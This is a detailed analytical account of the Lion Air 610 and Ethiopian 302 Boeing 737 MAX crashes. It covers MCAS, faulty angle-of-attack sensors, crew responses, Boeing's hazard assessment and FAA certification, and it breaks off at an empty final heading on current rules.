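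When the stick shaker starts at liftoff and the two airspeeds disagree, the problem looks like unreliable airspeed, a familiar fault that can have a simple cause, such as a blocked probe. The IAS DISAGREE checklist referred crews to the Airspeed Unreliable checklist. Its first steps were to disconnect the autopilot and autothrottle and set a known nose attitude and thrust. Later steps helped crews work out which display to trust.

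The checklist's advice was sound for the displays, since the airspeed readings were unreliable, and disconnecting the autothrottle would have let the crew reduce thrust. But the checklist did not address the stabilizer, and it left the autopilot off. With the autopilot off, MCAS could operate once the crew retracted the flaps.

### Why MCAS did not look like a runaway stabilizer

The 737's checklist for a runaway stabilizer, which ended with the cutout switches, would stop MCAS. It described continuous trim movement that the pilots had not commanded. The usual picture is of a motor that keeps running, with the trim wheels spinning beside the pilots' knees until someone cuts the power.

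MCAS ran for only a few seconds at a time. If a pilot pressed the trim switches, the stabilizer moved the way the pilot wanted, so the trim system seemed to be working. A pilot who looked at the trim wheels during the pause that followed would have seen nothing wrong.

KNKT notes that the Speed Trim System operates most often during takeoff, climb and go-around, so 737 pilots were used to seeing the trim wheels turn by themselves while flying by hand. Speed Trim moves the stabilizer nose-down when the aircraft slows, and the captain's display showed a falsely low airspeed. A captain who noticed the nose-down trim could reasonably have taken it for Speed Trim operating normally.

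AOPA reports that many pilots faulted the Lion Air crew for not using the cutout switches, as the crew of the previous flight had done. The criticism is partly fair, because trim that keeps reversing the pilot's inputs is abnormal whatever the checklist calls it, and pilots did not need to know about MCAS to cut power to the trim motor. But recognising a runaway, though necessary, did not guarantee a recovery. The Ethiopian crew did use the switches, but by then the stabilizer was so far out of trim that the next step, trimming by hand, failed.

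### The AOA DISAGREE alert that most aircraft lacked

The AOA DISAGREE message should have alerted the pilots that the two sensors disagreed. Boeing introduced it on the 737 NG in 2006 at customers' request and intended it to be standard on the MAX. It did not appear on the Lion Air aircraft, even though the sensors disagreed by twice the amount required to trigger it.

Because of an error in the display software delivered to Boeing, the alert worked only if an airline had bought Boeing's optional angle-of-attack gauge. About 20 percent of airlines had bought the gauge, but Lion Air had not.

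Boeing found the error in 2017, within months of the first MAX deliveries. It decided that the missing alert did not affect safety and planned to fix it in a software update due in the third quarter of 2020. After the Lion Air crash, a Boeing safety review board agreed that it did not affect safety, but the company brought the update forward. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's investigation report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), criticised Boeing for a lack of transparency about the alert.

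Boeing argued that pilots fly by airspeed, altitude and attitude, and that the alert only adds information. The alert's checklist partly supports this. It listed no actions for pilots, only a caution that airspeed and altitude might be wrong. A crew that saw the message would have had one explanation for the stick shaker and the conflicting displays, and perhaps more reason to ignore the stall warning. They would still have had to connect a faulty sensor with a moving stabilizer.

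The alert would probably have been more useful to mechanics, who already had a maintenance procedure for AOA DISAGREE. KNKT listed the missing alert as a contributing factor because, without it, the crew who flew the Lion Air aircraft the evening before the accident could report only the symptoms they saw, and the mechanics in Jakarta had nothing that pointed them to the sensor.

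## What happened on the three flights

The Jakarta mechanics had no reason to suspect the sensor, which a mechanic in Denpasar, Bali, had fitted on 28 October 2018 to fix a different fault. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed less than 14 hours after the part reached Denpasar.

### The sensor change and the flight from Denpasar

The captain's airspeed and altitude displays had been dropping out since 26 October, when the aircraft flew from Tianjin, China, to Manado, Indonesia. According to KNKT, mechanics in Manado and Denpasar ran self-tests, cleared the fault messages and released the aircraft, and the displays failed again. On 27 October, back in Manado, a mechanic reached a step in the fault-finding procedure that called for wiring checks. The mechanic skipped them because it was raining and there was a risk of lightning, and reseated some connectors instead. The next morning the pilots complained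 that the problem kept coming back, and the mechanic suggested dealing with it in Denpasar.

The displays failed on that flight too, and the mechanic in Denpasar decided to replace the left angle-of-attack sensor. Denpasar had no spare, so the aircraft stayed on the ground until one arrived from Batam at about 18:00 local time. It was a refurbished part from Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida, and it read 21 degrees too high.

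The recommended installation test needed a special fixture, which Denpasar did not have either. The manual allowed a simpler check, moving the vane by hand to known positions, but the mechanic did not record the readings. KNKT received photographs, including one of the captain's display supposedly taken after the replacement, but the clock on the display showed a time before the spare had arrived.

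Lion Air Flight 043 then left for Jakarta. The captain's stick shaker ran throughout the flight, the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed, and MCAS repeatedly trimmed the nose down. KNKT found nothing about MCAS in the flight manual or the training, so the pilots had only the symptoms to work from. They recognised a problem with the trim and moved the stabilizer trim switches to CUTOUT, which cut its power and stopped the trimming. They then continued the flight.

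Their defect report listed some of the malfunctions but left out the stick shaker and the use of the cutout switches. With those two facts, the next crew would have known that the trim had been moving by itself and that cutting its power had solved the problem. A mechanic who knew that the stick shaker had run for the whole flight on one side might also have suspected the angle-of-attack sensor that a colleague had just fitted on that side.

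The next crew may not have considered even the faults that were logged. The cockpit voice recorder captured their briefing before departure, which covered an unserviceable radio navigation receiver, the taxi route, the runway, the cruising altitude and the weather. It captured no discussion of the previous flight's problems.

### Lion Air Flight 610

Flight 610 began its takeoff at 23:20 UTC (06:20 in Jakarta). The captain, who was flying, had about 6,000 flight hours and the first officer about 5,200, most of them on 737s.

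The two pilots had trouble communicating from the start. Four seconds after liftoff, the first officer pointed out that the airspeeds disagreed and asked whether the captain intended to return. The captain did not answer. At 23:21:37 the captain asked for the memory items for unreliable airspeed (steps pilots must know by heart), and the first officer did not respond. The first officer asked the controller for the plane's altitude because one display showed 790 feet and the other 1,040, and soon afterwards reported a flight control problem. MCAS had not yet activated, but elevator feel shift may already have been making the control column heavier.

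The flaps finished retracting at 23:22:33. Automatic trim immediately ran nose-down for about 10 seconds, moving the stabilizer from 6.1 units to 3.8. Eight seconds in, the captain called for the flaps to be extended again, then trimmed nose-up for 5 seconds. The aircraft lost about 600 feet.

Extending the flaps prevented MCAS from activating for more than two and a half minutes. The Speed Trim System probably caused several brief nose-down movements in that time. Nothing in KNKT's chronology suggests that the pilots connected the flaps with the trim. At 23:24:52 the flaps began to retract again, with no discussion on the voice recorder. They finished retracting at 23:25:27, and MCAS started in the same second.

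KNKT's chronology contains 27 automatic nose-down trim commands with the flaps up. One came at 23:22:33, 21 between 23:25:27 and when the captain handed over control, and 5 afterwards. KNKT labels only 25 of them as MCAS, but the other two occurred under the same conditions and moved the stabilizer in the same way.

The captain countered the 21 middle activations, which started on average every 15 or 16 seconds. Most of his trim inputs lasted between 3 and 7 seconds, and they kept the stabilizer between about 4.5 and 6.3 units. This left him little attention for working out the cause, and the first officer had none to spare. The first officer took 3 minutes and 40 seconds from the captain's first request to find the unreliable airspeed checklist and begin reading it. MCAS restarted 10 seconds later. Between 23:26:32 and 23:30:02, controllers also gave the crew seven heading instructions,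 even though they knew about the flight control problem. The captain sent for an engineer who was travelling as a passenger.

At 23:30:48 the captain asked the first officer for the second time to take over. At the first request, at about 23:22:14, the first officer had asked for time. KNKT's account of the handover includes no warning that the aircraft needed constant trimming. The first officer trimmed nose-up for 3 seconds, which left the stabilizer at 5.4 units, and announced that he had control.

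After the handover, the first officer trimmed much less than the captain had and mostly pulled back on the column. The force he applied reached 65 pounds with the stabilizer at 2.9 units, 82 pounds at 1.3 and 93 pounds at 0.3. The captain was on the radio, explaining that the altitude displays disagreed and asking controllers to keep other traffic 3,000 feet clear above and below. When the first officer said that the aircraft was flying down, the captain replied that it was okay. The aircraft was then descending at about 1,900 feet per minute, and about ten seconds later at more than 10,000. The recordings end at 23:31:55, just over a minute after the handover.

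The difference between the two pilots may not have been due to skill alone. The captain had more than five minutes to get used to the trimming, while the first officer was busy with a checklist and the radio. The first officer then took over an aircraft whose fault neither pilot had identified. The first officer's training records include difficulty controlling the aircraft by hand in 2016 and trouble with stall recovery in 2017, but it is not clear that a pilot with better handling skills would have understood in one minute what the captain had not explained.

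### The instructions of November 2018

Boeing sent airlines a bulletin in November 2018. The FAA followed with an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding order that put the same instructions into the flight manual. As EAIB quotes the directive, a single falsely high angle-of-attack reading could lead to repeated nose-down trim commands, which could make the plane lose a lot of altitude and possibly hit the ground.

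Boeing and the FAA told pilots to respond with the runaway stabilizer checklist. Pilots could use electric trim to take the force off the column before they moved the cutout switches, and then had to leave the switches at CUTOUT for the rest of the flight. These instructions covered the two points on which the Ethiopian flight later went wrong, but they presented trimming first as optional, even though the procedure depended on it.

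Regulators around the world, including Ethiopia's, required airlines to pass on these instructions but did not require formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. Ethiopian Airlines revised its MAX manuals on the day the FAA issued the directive, as Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* notes. It sent the information to pilots only through Logipad, its system for distributing documents. BEA, the French investigation agency, objects in *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* that this gave the airline no way to check that pilots had read and understood it. The captain of Flight 302 had his last simulator check on 1 October 2018, four weeks before the Lion Air crash.

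### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

Flight 302 began its takeoff roll at 05:37:51 UTC on 10 March 2019. The captain, who was flying, was 29 and had 8,122 flight hours, 103 of them on the MAX. The first officer was 25 and had 361 hours in total.

The left angle-of-attack reading went wrong at 05:38:44, just after liftoff. The EAIB's times put this 53 seconds after the start of the takeoff roll, although the NTSB has given the interval as 44 seconds. The reading rose to 74.5 degrees while the right sensor read about 15, and the captain's stick shaker started. The captain lowered the nose from 15 degrees to 7 or 8, the right reaction to a stall warning, and then tried to engage the autopilot. The first two attempts failed, and the third succeeded at 05:39:23, about 1,000 feet above the ground.

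The autopilot was using the same bad data. A computer had calculated a false minimum speed higher than the speed set for the climb, so the autopilot adopted the false minimum as its target and lowered the nose to accelerate. When it disconnected itself after 32 seconds, the aircraft was descending at about 1,400 feet per minute, and MCAS had not yet activated. The captain had already ordered the flaps up. They finished retracting four seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and MCAS activated.

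EAIB's report gives these values for the rest of the flight. The airspeeds come from the first officer's side, which was unaffected.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabilizer afterwards | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | First MCAS command, 9 s | 2.1 units | 267 knots |
| 05:40:14 | Captain trims nose-up, 2 s | 2.3 | |
| 05:40:22 | Second MCAS command, about 7 s; captain trims nose-up, 9 s | 2.3 | |
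| 05:40:38 | Crew moves switches to CUTOUT | 2.3 | 332 |
| 05:40:43 | Third MCAS command, motor unpowered | 2.3 | |
| 05:41:21 | Overspeed warning starts | 2.3 | 340 |
| 05:43:11 | Power back on; two short nose-up inputs | 2.3 | 367 |
| 05:43:21 | Fourth MCAS command, 5 s | 1.0 | |
| 05:43:44 | Recordings end | | 500 |

The stabilizer was at 4.6 units when the autopilot disconnected. The first MCAS command reduced this by 2.5 units, and the captain restored only 0.2. The captain's second input was much longer and, as BEA notes, fully countered the second MCAS command. But this only returned the stabilizer to its position before that command, leaving nearly all of the first command's change uncorrected.

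The first officer proposed using the cutout switches 35 seconds after MCAS first activated, and the captain agreed at once. At cutout, the aircraft was about 1,500 feet above the airfield and climbing slightly, and the captain was pulling back on the control column with about 80 pounds of force.

With the stabilizer fixed at 2.3 units, the pilots held the nose up for the next two and a half minutes by pulling on the control columns with an average force of 94 pounds. The nose rose when both pulled and sank when only one did. At 05:41:46 the captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer unfolded the trim wheel's handle, tried it, and reported about five seconds later that it was not working. At that speed, the air loads on the badly mistrimmed tail made the wheel too heavy to turn.

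The engines stayed near takeoff thrust throughout, at about 94 percent of their rated fan speed. Both pilots said "speed" when the overspeed warning sounded, but neither reduced thrust. They may have been reluctant to give up power while trying to climb. The captain wanted to reach 14,000 feet, the minimum safe altitude in that area, and the airport is at more than 7,600 feet. But less thrust would have meant less speed, which would have made the control column and trim wheel easier to move.

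At 05:43:04 the captain said that the pitch was not enough, and a few seconds later he told the first officer to put them up. The voice recorder picked up a click that sounded like the cutout switches being turned back on. No recorder channel tracks these switches directly, but the flight recorder registers the pilots' electric trim only when both switches are in the normal position. It registered two short nose-up inputs soon after the click. The crew also tried the autopilot again, without success.

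Those two short inputs probably did harm. MCAS had issued only one command while the power was off, as expected from its control law, and the two brief presses reset it without removing a useful amount of mistrim. Five seconds after the second press, MCAS moved the stabilizer from 2.3 units to 1.0. Near the end of that command, the pilots' pull fell from 100 pounds to 78, and within 3.5 seconds the nose dropped from half a degree above the horizon to almost 8 degrees below it. They pulled harder again (EAIB gives the maximum as 110 pounds in its summary and 180 in its detailed account), but the nose kept falling. At the end of the recording, the aircraft was more than 40 degrees nose-down.

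### What damaged the Ethiopian sensor

EAIB blames the left sensor's false data on electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production. In a passage quoted by AirInsight, it attributes the sensor failure to "production quality defects" and says MCAS would not have activated without that failure. The US NTSB (2023) called the electrical explanation unsupported by evidence and maintained that a bird strike was the most likely cause.

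EAIB bases its case largely on the aircraft's history. In December 2018, within weeks of delivery, pilots reported erratic altitude and vertical speed displays and an uncommanded roll with the autopilot on. In the days before the accident, the auxiliary power unit (a small engine that supplies electricity on the ground) had faults, and a power socket in the cockpit did not work. EAIB points out that a bird strike cannot explain any of these earlier problems.

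These faults do not explain the accident either. Mechanics tested the systems involved in the December reports and found no fault, and the problems had not come back. A dead power socket has no obvious connection with a sensor on the nose. An electrical cause would also have to account for the very specific way the sensor failed.

The timing of the heater warning shows that the vane's heater and its angle reading failed together. The warning came on 4 seconds after the reading went wrong, and EAIB explains that it normally lags the loss of current by 3 to 5 seconds. An impact that tore off the vane would have broken the heater wires and freed the shaft at the same moment. The sensor's internal counterweight normally balances the vane. With the vane gone, the weight would tend to swing the shaft to an extreme position and hold it there. The recorded angle did climb from about 36 degrees to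 74.5 in three quarters of a second, and then stayed very high. According to BEA, the sensor's manufacturer concluded from wind tunnel tests and modelling that an impact was the only possible explanation, and presented this to EAIB in September 2019.

The best evidence against a bird strike is that EAIB's team found nothing when it searched the runway. The team walked twice over an area about 3,000 feet long, and the staff who keep birds away from the runways had seen no remains either. But the first recorded deviation occurred over taxiway D, and the team had searched from around taxiway C towards D and back towards B. Debris from an aircraft climbing away at flying speed could easily have landed beyond that area.

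A bird strike is therefore the much more likely cause, though nobody has found physical proof of one. A bird strike would not excuse the design of MCAS, because birds often hit aircraft near airports and the loss of a single vane could lead MCAS to bring down an airliner.

### Whether the Ethiopian crew could have kept control

EAIB's statement of probable cause, in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, names only the repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS and the false data that triggered them. AirInsight quotes the investigators as finding that these inputs made the aircraft uncontrollable. The American and French agencies accepted that MCAS had contributed to the crash, but they also wanted the report to cover the crew's performance, and had been asking for this since they first saw a draft in January 2021. When EAIB published its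 final report in December 2022 without the American comments, the NTSB published them itself, a step that NTSB (2022) called unusual.

The American side argued, in comments sent to EAIB in March 2022, that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following the procedures in place at the time. BEA did not go quite as far, but argued that the crew's inadequate actions and poor coordination had contributed to the accident, especially before MCAS activated. It criticised the crew for not carrying out the stall recovery and unreliable airspeed procedures, for persisting with the autopilot, for trimming too little and for leaving the thrust high.

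National interest could have influenced the investigators' conclusions. The Americans represented the country where the aircraft was built, and the Ethiopians represented the country whose government owned the airline. France had less at stake, so BEA's broad agreement with the Americans carries some weight, although a French company makes part of the engines.

The recorder data support them on trim. If the aircraft was as far out of trim at cutout as when the first officer tried the wheel, the mistrim equalled one full MCAS command, which takes about 12.5 seconds of electric trim to remove at the rate recorded on the Lion Air flight. The captain had just held the trim switch for 9 seconds. If he had held it for another 12 or 13 before the crew cut power to the trim motor, one pilot could have flown the aircraft, and MCAS would have stayed disabled. The crew had a second chance at 05:43:11,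 when the power came back on. They had about ten seconds before the last MCAS command, enough to remove about 2 units of mistrim if the motor could still move the stabilizer against the air loads at 367 knots.

BEA's criticism of the crew's actions in the first minute is less convincing. Following the procedures would have meant disconnecting the autothrottle, and less thrust would have helped a great deal. But MCAS would still have started as soon as the flaps came up. BEA also thinks the crew probably never saw the airspeed and altitude messages, and the pilots didn't mention them in their conversation.

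EAIB responded to the criticism that the crew had not followed procedures by pointing to stress. In a passage quoted in Aviation Week's *French, U.S. Investigators*, it objects to the assumption that crews will stay in control and diagnose a fault quickly, since a sufficiently unusual situation can overwhelm them. The timing partly supports this. Only 38 seconds passed between the first MCAS command and the cutout, while the stick shaker was running and ground proximity warnings were sounding. The first officer had qualified on the 737 three months earlier. In that time the crew identified the right checklist item and acted on it. The Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report of 2019 had stated that the crew performed the runaway stabilizer checklist, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The crew did take the checklist's most important step, but they missed the advice to trim first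 and, later, the instruction to leave the power off.

BEA reports that pilots who flew the scenario in Boeing's engineering simulator found it instinctive to trim as much as they needed, though they recognised that the long inputs this required are uncommon in normal flight. This evidence is limited because pilots taking part in an accident investigation presumably knew what was coming. The captains of both accident flights used the trim switches, but neither fully relieved the force on the column.

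The aircraft could fairly be called uncontrollable in its last 20 seconds, but not at 05:40:38, when the electric trim still worked. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* more accurately describes opposing MCAS as increasingly difficult and eventually impossible. The Americans are probably right that a crew could have saved the aircraft with the procedures it had, and EAIB was wrong to leave the crew's actions out of its causes. But the American argument is about whether a crew could recover, and is little help in judging how often ordinary crews would. Three crews flew a MAX with a falsely high sensor reading feeding MCAS. Only one landed, and the one crew that had written instructions for the fault crashed.

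## Why the design counted on pilots to correct a false activation

Boeing considered in 2012, six years before the first accident, that MCAS might activate falsely. It judged the failure tolerable because it expected pilots to correct it within seconds. That expectation also determined whether MCAS could rely on one sensor.

### How the severity of a failure sets the safeguards

A manufacturer begins a safety assessment with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers ask what would happen if each function on the aircraft stopped working, or worked when it should not. They rank each failure by the severity of its effect, and that ranking determines how rare the failure has to be.

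| Class | Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin; the crew may not do its tasks accurately or completely | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | The aircraft cannot continue flying and land safely | 1 in 1 billion |

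Boeing ranked a false MCAS activation as major in the normal flight envelope, which covers ordinary airline flying. A single sensor was reliable enough for a failure ranked as major. KNKT notes that MCAS would generally have needed measurements from two sensors if Boeing had ranked the failure as hazardous.

The ranking also determined how closely Boeing had to study the failure. Hazardous and catastrophic failures call for two further analyses. One starts from each part that could fail and traces the effects, and the other starts from a dangerous outcome and traces the faults that could cause it. A major failure normally requires neither, so Boeing did not have to do them. KNKT believes the first analysis could have identified the single sensor as a weak point, a finding that could have shown the ranking was wrong.

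KNKT made a rough check of the sensor's reliability at the time of the Lion Air accident. It assumed 250 aircraft in service, each flying 2,000 hours with two sensors:

250 × 2,000 × 2 = 1,000,000 sensor-hours

One failure in that time gives a rate of 1 in a million, which is a tenth of the limit for a major failure and ten times the limit for a hazardous one. A single failure is little to base a rate on, and the longer record of earlier 737s suggests about 1 in 10 million. Both rates are far above the limit for a catastrophic failure.

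Boeing did rank a false activation as hazardous in the operational flight envelope, which extends to rarer manoeuvres such as steep turns. JATR found that Boeing met the stricter limit partly by counting how seldom an aircraft flies there, which it put at 1 in 1,000. The failure itself could then be as likely as 1 in 10,000:

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

JATR objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing flight test cases and was not meant for this kind of calculation.

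The calculations had no term for the pilots. A simple version with one would be

accident rate = rate of false activations × share of crews that fail to recover

At KNKT's rate of 1 in a million, no more than 1 crew in 1,000 could fail if the accident rate was to stay within 1 in a billion. Boeing did not have to show that crews were this reliable. KNKT points out that the probability analysis excludes human error, even though manufacturers often rely on the crew to contain a failure.

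### Four seconds to respond

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) sets out four assumptions behind Boeing's ranking:

- Pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would immediately relieve a heavy control force by trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
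- Pilots would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

Boeing used these assumptions for the flight controls of all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. The third came from the FAA's flight test guide, which stated that heavy forces would not last long because the pilot would trim them away.

The expected response time also came from guidance for flight tests. According to JATR, the FAA told test pilots to wait before responding to a deliberate fault, often 1 second for recognition and 3 for reaction. Manufacturers seem to have turned this minimum delay for test pilots into a prediction of how quickly airline pilots would respond. In 4 seconds, MCAS would move the stabilizer

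4 × 0.27 ≈ 1.1 degrees

which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome without difficulty.

JATR found no studies that supported these times. The 3-second figure goes back at least to 1968 guidance on autopilots, written when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than 1 second. In FAA experiments, some general aviation pilots had taken many seconds, or even minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. A NASA study found that airline pilots also took substantially longer than the guidance suggested, even when they expected the event.

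The pilots used the control column as Boeing had assumed they would, but not the trim. The captain of Lion Air Flight 610 pulled back within 2 seconds of the first MCAS activation, but used the trim switches only after MCAS had run for 10 seconds. At the second activation, he trimmed after 8 seconds. On the flight the evening before, the captain pulled back within 2 or 3 seconds, but the crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 activations, to use the cutout switches. That crew landed safely, having found the solution partly by experiment. The NTSB adds that the captain switched the power back on, saw the problem return almost immediately, and cut the power again.

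### How MCAS grew from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Boeing originally designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed. This early version could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, out of 4.2 degrees of available nose-down movement. The New York Times reported in June 2019 that it would act only if the aircraft had both a high angle of attack and a high load factor, which is lift divided by weight. Load factor is 1 in steady level flight and rises in a steep turn.

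Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also needed MCAS near the stall at low speed. An aircraft can approach a stall in straight flight with a load factor of about 1, so Boeing could no longer make a high load factor a condition for activating MCAS. In March 2016, Boeing decided to let MCAS move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at low Mach numbers, with the limit decreasing to 0.65 degrees at high ones.

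Removing the second condition mattered as much as increasing the movement. Neither accident aircraft was in a steep turn or a hard pull-up when MCAS first activated, so the original version would probably have stayed inactive despite the false reading.

Boeing reviewed the hazard ranking after the change and kept it at major. It reasoned that high speed was the critical case, and the limit there had barely changed. This makes some aerodynamic sense. The effect of a stabilizer movement rises roughly with the square of speed, and

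√(2.5 ÷ 0.65) ≈ 2

so 2.5 degrees has about the same effect as 0.65 degrees at twice the speed. But the aircraft may not stay slow. The Ethiopian aircraft accelerated from 267 knots at the first MCAS command to 367 knots when the crew restored power to the trim motor, which nearly doubled the effect of each degree:

(367 ÷ 267)² ≈ 1.9

KNKT's report is inconsistent about whether Boeing tried the full 2.5 degrees in a simulator. KNKT writes in one passage that Boeing did so and rated the result minor, but in another that Boeing simulated only 0.6 degrees. The first version is more likely, since the NTSB also describes a simulator evaluation after the change.

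The reports agree that Boeing did not simulate repeated MCAS activations. Its engineers and test pilots discussed them during development and decided that several would be no worse than one, because the pilot would retrim the aircraft each time. The assessment therefore left out MCAS's most dangerous behaviour.

Boeing also failed to update some of the safety documents. JATR found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of MCAS after Revision C of the software's requirements, which contained only the high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E.

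The FAA knew that MCAS could now move the stabilizer four times as far, but not everyone who needed this information had it. According to KNKT, Boeing briefed the FAA's flight test staff and gave the agency an updated system description. But without an updated safety assessment, the FAA's flight control specialists may not have known about the change. JATR found that the information was scattered among several documents and that important assumptions were recorded only in Boeing's internal papers.

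The FAA also had few people to oversee Boeing's certification work. It had authorised a group of about 1,500 Boeing employees to carry out this work on its behalf, and the FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers. The FAA at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, but later delegated that review to the Boeing group.

### What happened when a test pilot was slow

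A 2012 Boeing simulator test showed that the outcome of a false activation depended heavily on how quickly the pilot responded. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and rated the outcome catastrophic. In its internal record, Boeing gave about 4 seconds as a typical reaction time and attributed the catastrophic result to the aircraft's overspeed. Boeing kept the hazard ranked as "major" and did not tell the FAA about the result.

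The one slow response showed that the same failure could fall into either class depending on the pilot, but not how often airline pilots would be that slow. Boeing therefore needed good evidence that slow responses would be extremely rare. The result became more relevant in 2016, when Boeing revised MCAS. At low speed, the revised version could by itself command close to 2.7 degrees of stabilizer movement, which is how far the stabilizer travels in 10 seconds at the MCAS rate.

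The tests were also easier than a real failure. To imitate a false activation, Boeing moved the simulator's stabilizer directly instead of feeding MCAS a false angle of attack. The pilots saw the trim wheel move, felt the column get heavier and noticed the nose drop, but they had no stick shaker and no airspeed or altitude alerts. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to study how pilots responded to the stabilizer's movement, whatever the cause. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect that response.

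Another Boeing analysis covered false angle-of-attack data, but only for failures on both sides of the aircraft. In its worst case, one sensor was lost and the other then gave a false reading. Boeing judged that this could be catastrophic until the crew recognised it, but was improbable enough to meet the rules. JATR reports that Boeing did not analyse lesser sensor failures separately, since it had already covered the worst case, and did not revisit the analysis when it added MCAS.

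This reasoning is flawed because a worst case covers a lesser one in severity but not in likelihood. A single false reading is far more likely than two sensor failures on the same flight, and with MCAS it could be just as deadly.

JATR also found that relying on pilots as the main safeguard went against Boeing's own instructions for safe design. Under those instructions, engineers should first have tried to eliminate the hazard, or to reduce it through design features or warnings. Boeing instead updated hazard assessments from the 737 NG, and JATR thought these documented a finished design more than they guided it.

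### Why pilots were not told about MCAS

A draft of the pilots' operations manual described MCAS. In March 2016, the same month it decided to expand the function, Boeing proposed to the FAA that the description be removed from the manual and the list of differences from the 737 NG. KNKT reports that the FAA accepted Boeing's reasons but did not formally record the discussion. The FAA's final report on pilot training for the MAX, issued in July 2017, did not list MCAS among the differences.

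Boeing argued that MCAS worked automatically in the background, that crews were not expected to encounter it in normal operation, and that existing procedures would handle any malfunction. A certification rule supported part of this argument. It bars manuals from including information that does not bear directly on airworthiness or that concerns things outside the crew's control.

Boeing left MCAS out of the manual because pilots had no part in operating it. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the hazard assessment, in which Boeing ranked a false activation as major because it expected pilots to stop it. KNKT notes that the discussions about the manual did not consider the kind of failure that happened on the Lion Air flight. Boeing also relied on pilots remembering the runaway stabilizer procedure, but left it out of the training for pilots moving to the MAX.

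Boeing had a financial reason to keep the list of differences short because it had promised airlines a computer-based training course instead of simulator sessions. The House committee found that Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. The committee also obtained minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training. They recommended describing it outside the company as an addition to the Speed Trim System.

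JATR reports that the FAA was concerned the combined changes from the 737 NG might require more training than the computer-based course. Boeing replied that there was no precedent for considering the changes together and that FAA guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this answer on 26 January 2016, about two months before Boeing proposed removing MCAS from the manual.

The 2013 minutes show that Boeing employees had connected the description of MCAS with training requirements years before that proposal, though the cost of simulator training does not prove Boeing's motive for making it. US prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA group that set the training requirements. A federal judge dismissed the case in November 2025 at the Justice Department's request.

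### How Boeing and the FAA defended the approval

Boeing and the FAA both said that the certification had complied with FAA regulations. Boeing had followed guidance for manufacturers to expect pilots to trim promptly, and had used the same assumptions on its other aircraft. It also told investigators that in the hazard simulations, MCAS had run to its limit and beyond before the pilots began to recover. It said the pilots could recover with the elevator alone, although trim and the cutout switches were available. Pilots of the 737 were supposed to know the runaway stabilizer procedure by heart.

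This reasonably explains why a single activation looked manageable, but it doesn't cover repeated activations, after which the elevator was no longer enough, or the simulator test in which the pilot responded slowly. KNKT said Boeing was wrong to believe that the cutout switches were not required, because the crew of the previous Lion Air flight had stopped the activations only by using them.

Compliance was also less clear than the defence suggests. The NTSB pointed out that the guidance allowed manufacturers to assume a correct response partly on condition that they showed their controls and warnings would minimise crew errors. JATR questioned a test of how the aircraft handled when out of trim. The rule called for the mistrim that builds up in 3 seconds. Boeing used the pilots' trim rate, although MCAS was faster:

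3 × 0.20 = 0.60 degrees

3 × 0.27 = 0.81 degrees

The House committee took the claim that the aircraft complied with the rules as evidence that the rules were flawed, since the aircraft had crashed twice in less than five months. It blamed both Boeing's design and the FAA's oversight.

### The FAA's forecast after the first crash

The FAA completed a risk analysis on 3 December 2018, five weeks after the Lion Air accident. It projected about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the MAX fleet if nobody changed MCAS. The FAA assumed a fleet of about 4,800 aircraft over 45 years, so the projection equals one accident every three years.

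The projection depended on another assumption about pilots. Peter DeFazio, the House committee's chair, said at a hearing in December 2019 that the FAA had expected 99 out of 100 crews to respond correctly within 10 seconds. This was more cautious than Boeing's 4 seconds, but there was already evidence against it. Two crews had met the fault, and one had crashed. If only 1 crew in 100 fails, the chance of at least one failure in two flights is

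1 − 0.99² ≈ 2 percent

The FAA could reply that neither crew had received the instructions it issued in November 2018. It was counting on those instructions to reduce the risk while Boeing changed the software.

Michael Stumo, whose daughter died on the Ethiopian flight, told Congress that the FAA had no excuse for inaction after the first crash. In *Statement of Michael Stumo* (2020), he criticised the agency for responding to the forecast with a directive to pilots instead of requiring a fix. The FAA had actually issued the directive almost four weeks before it completed the forecast. But his objection still has force, because the FAA knew the projected risk and let the aircraft keep flying with the original software.

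JATR gave an example of how weak such a directive can be. After a Helios Airways 737 crashed in 2005, the FAA ordered crews to put on their oxygen masks whenever the cabin altitude warning sounded. An FAA inspector was later in the cockpit of a major US airline's 737 when the warning sounded, and the crew did not put on their masks. JATR suggested that after a fatal accident, crews rehearse such a procedure in a briefing, such as before the first flight of the day. It also recommended that the FAA tolerate less risk while waiting for a permanent fix, for example 10 to 25 percent of the normal limit.

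### What the rules now require

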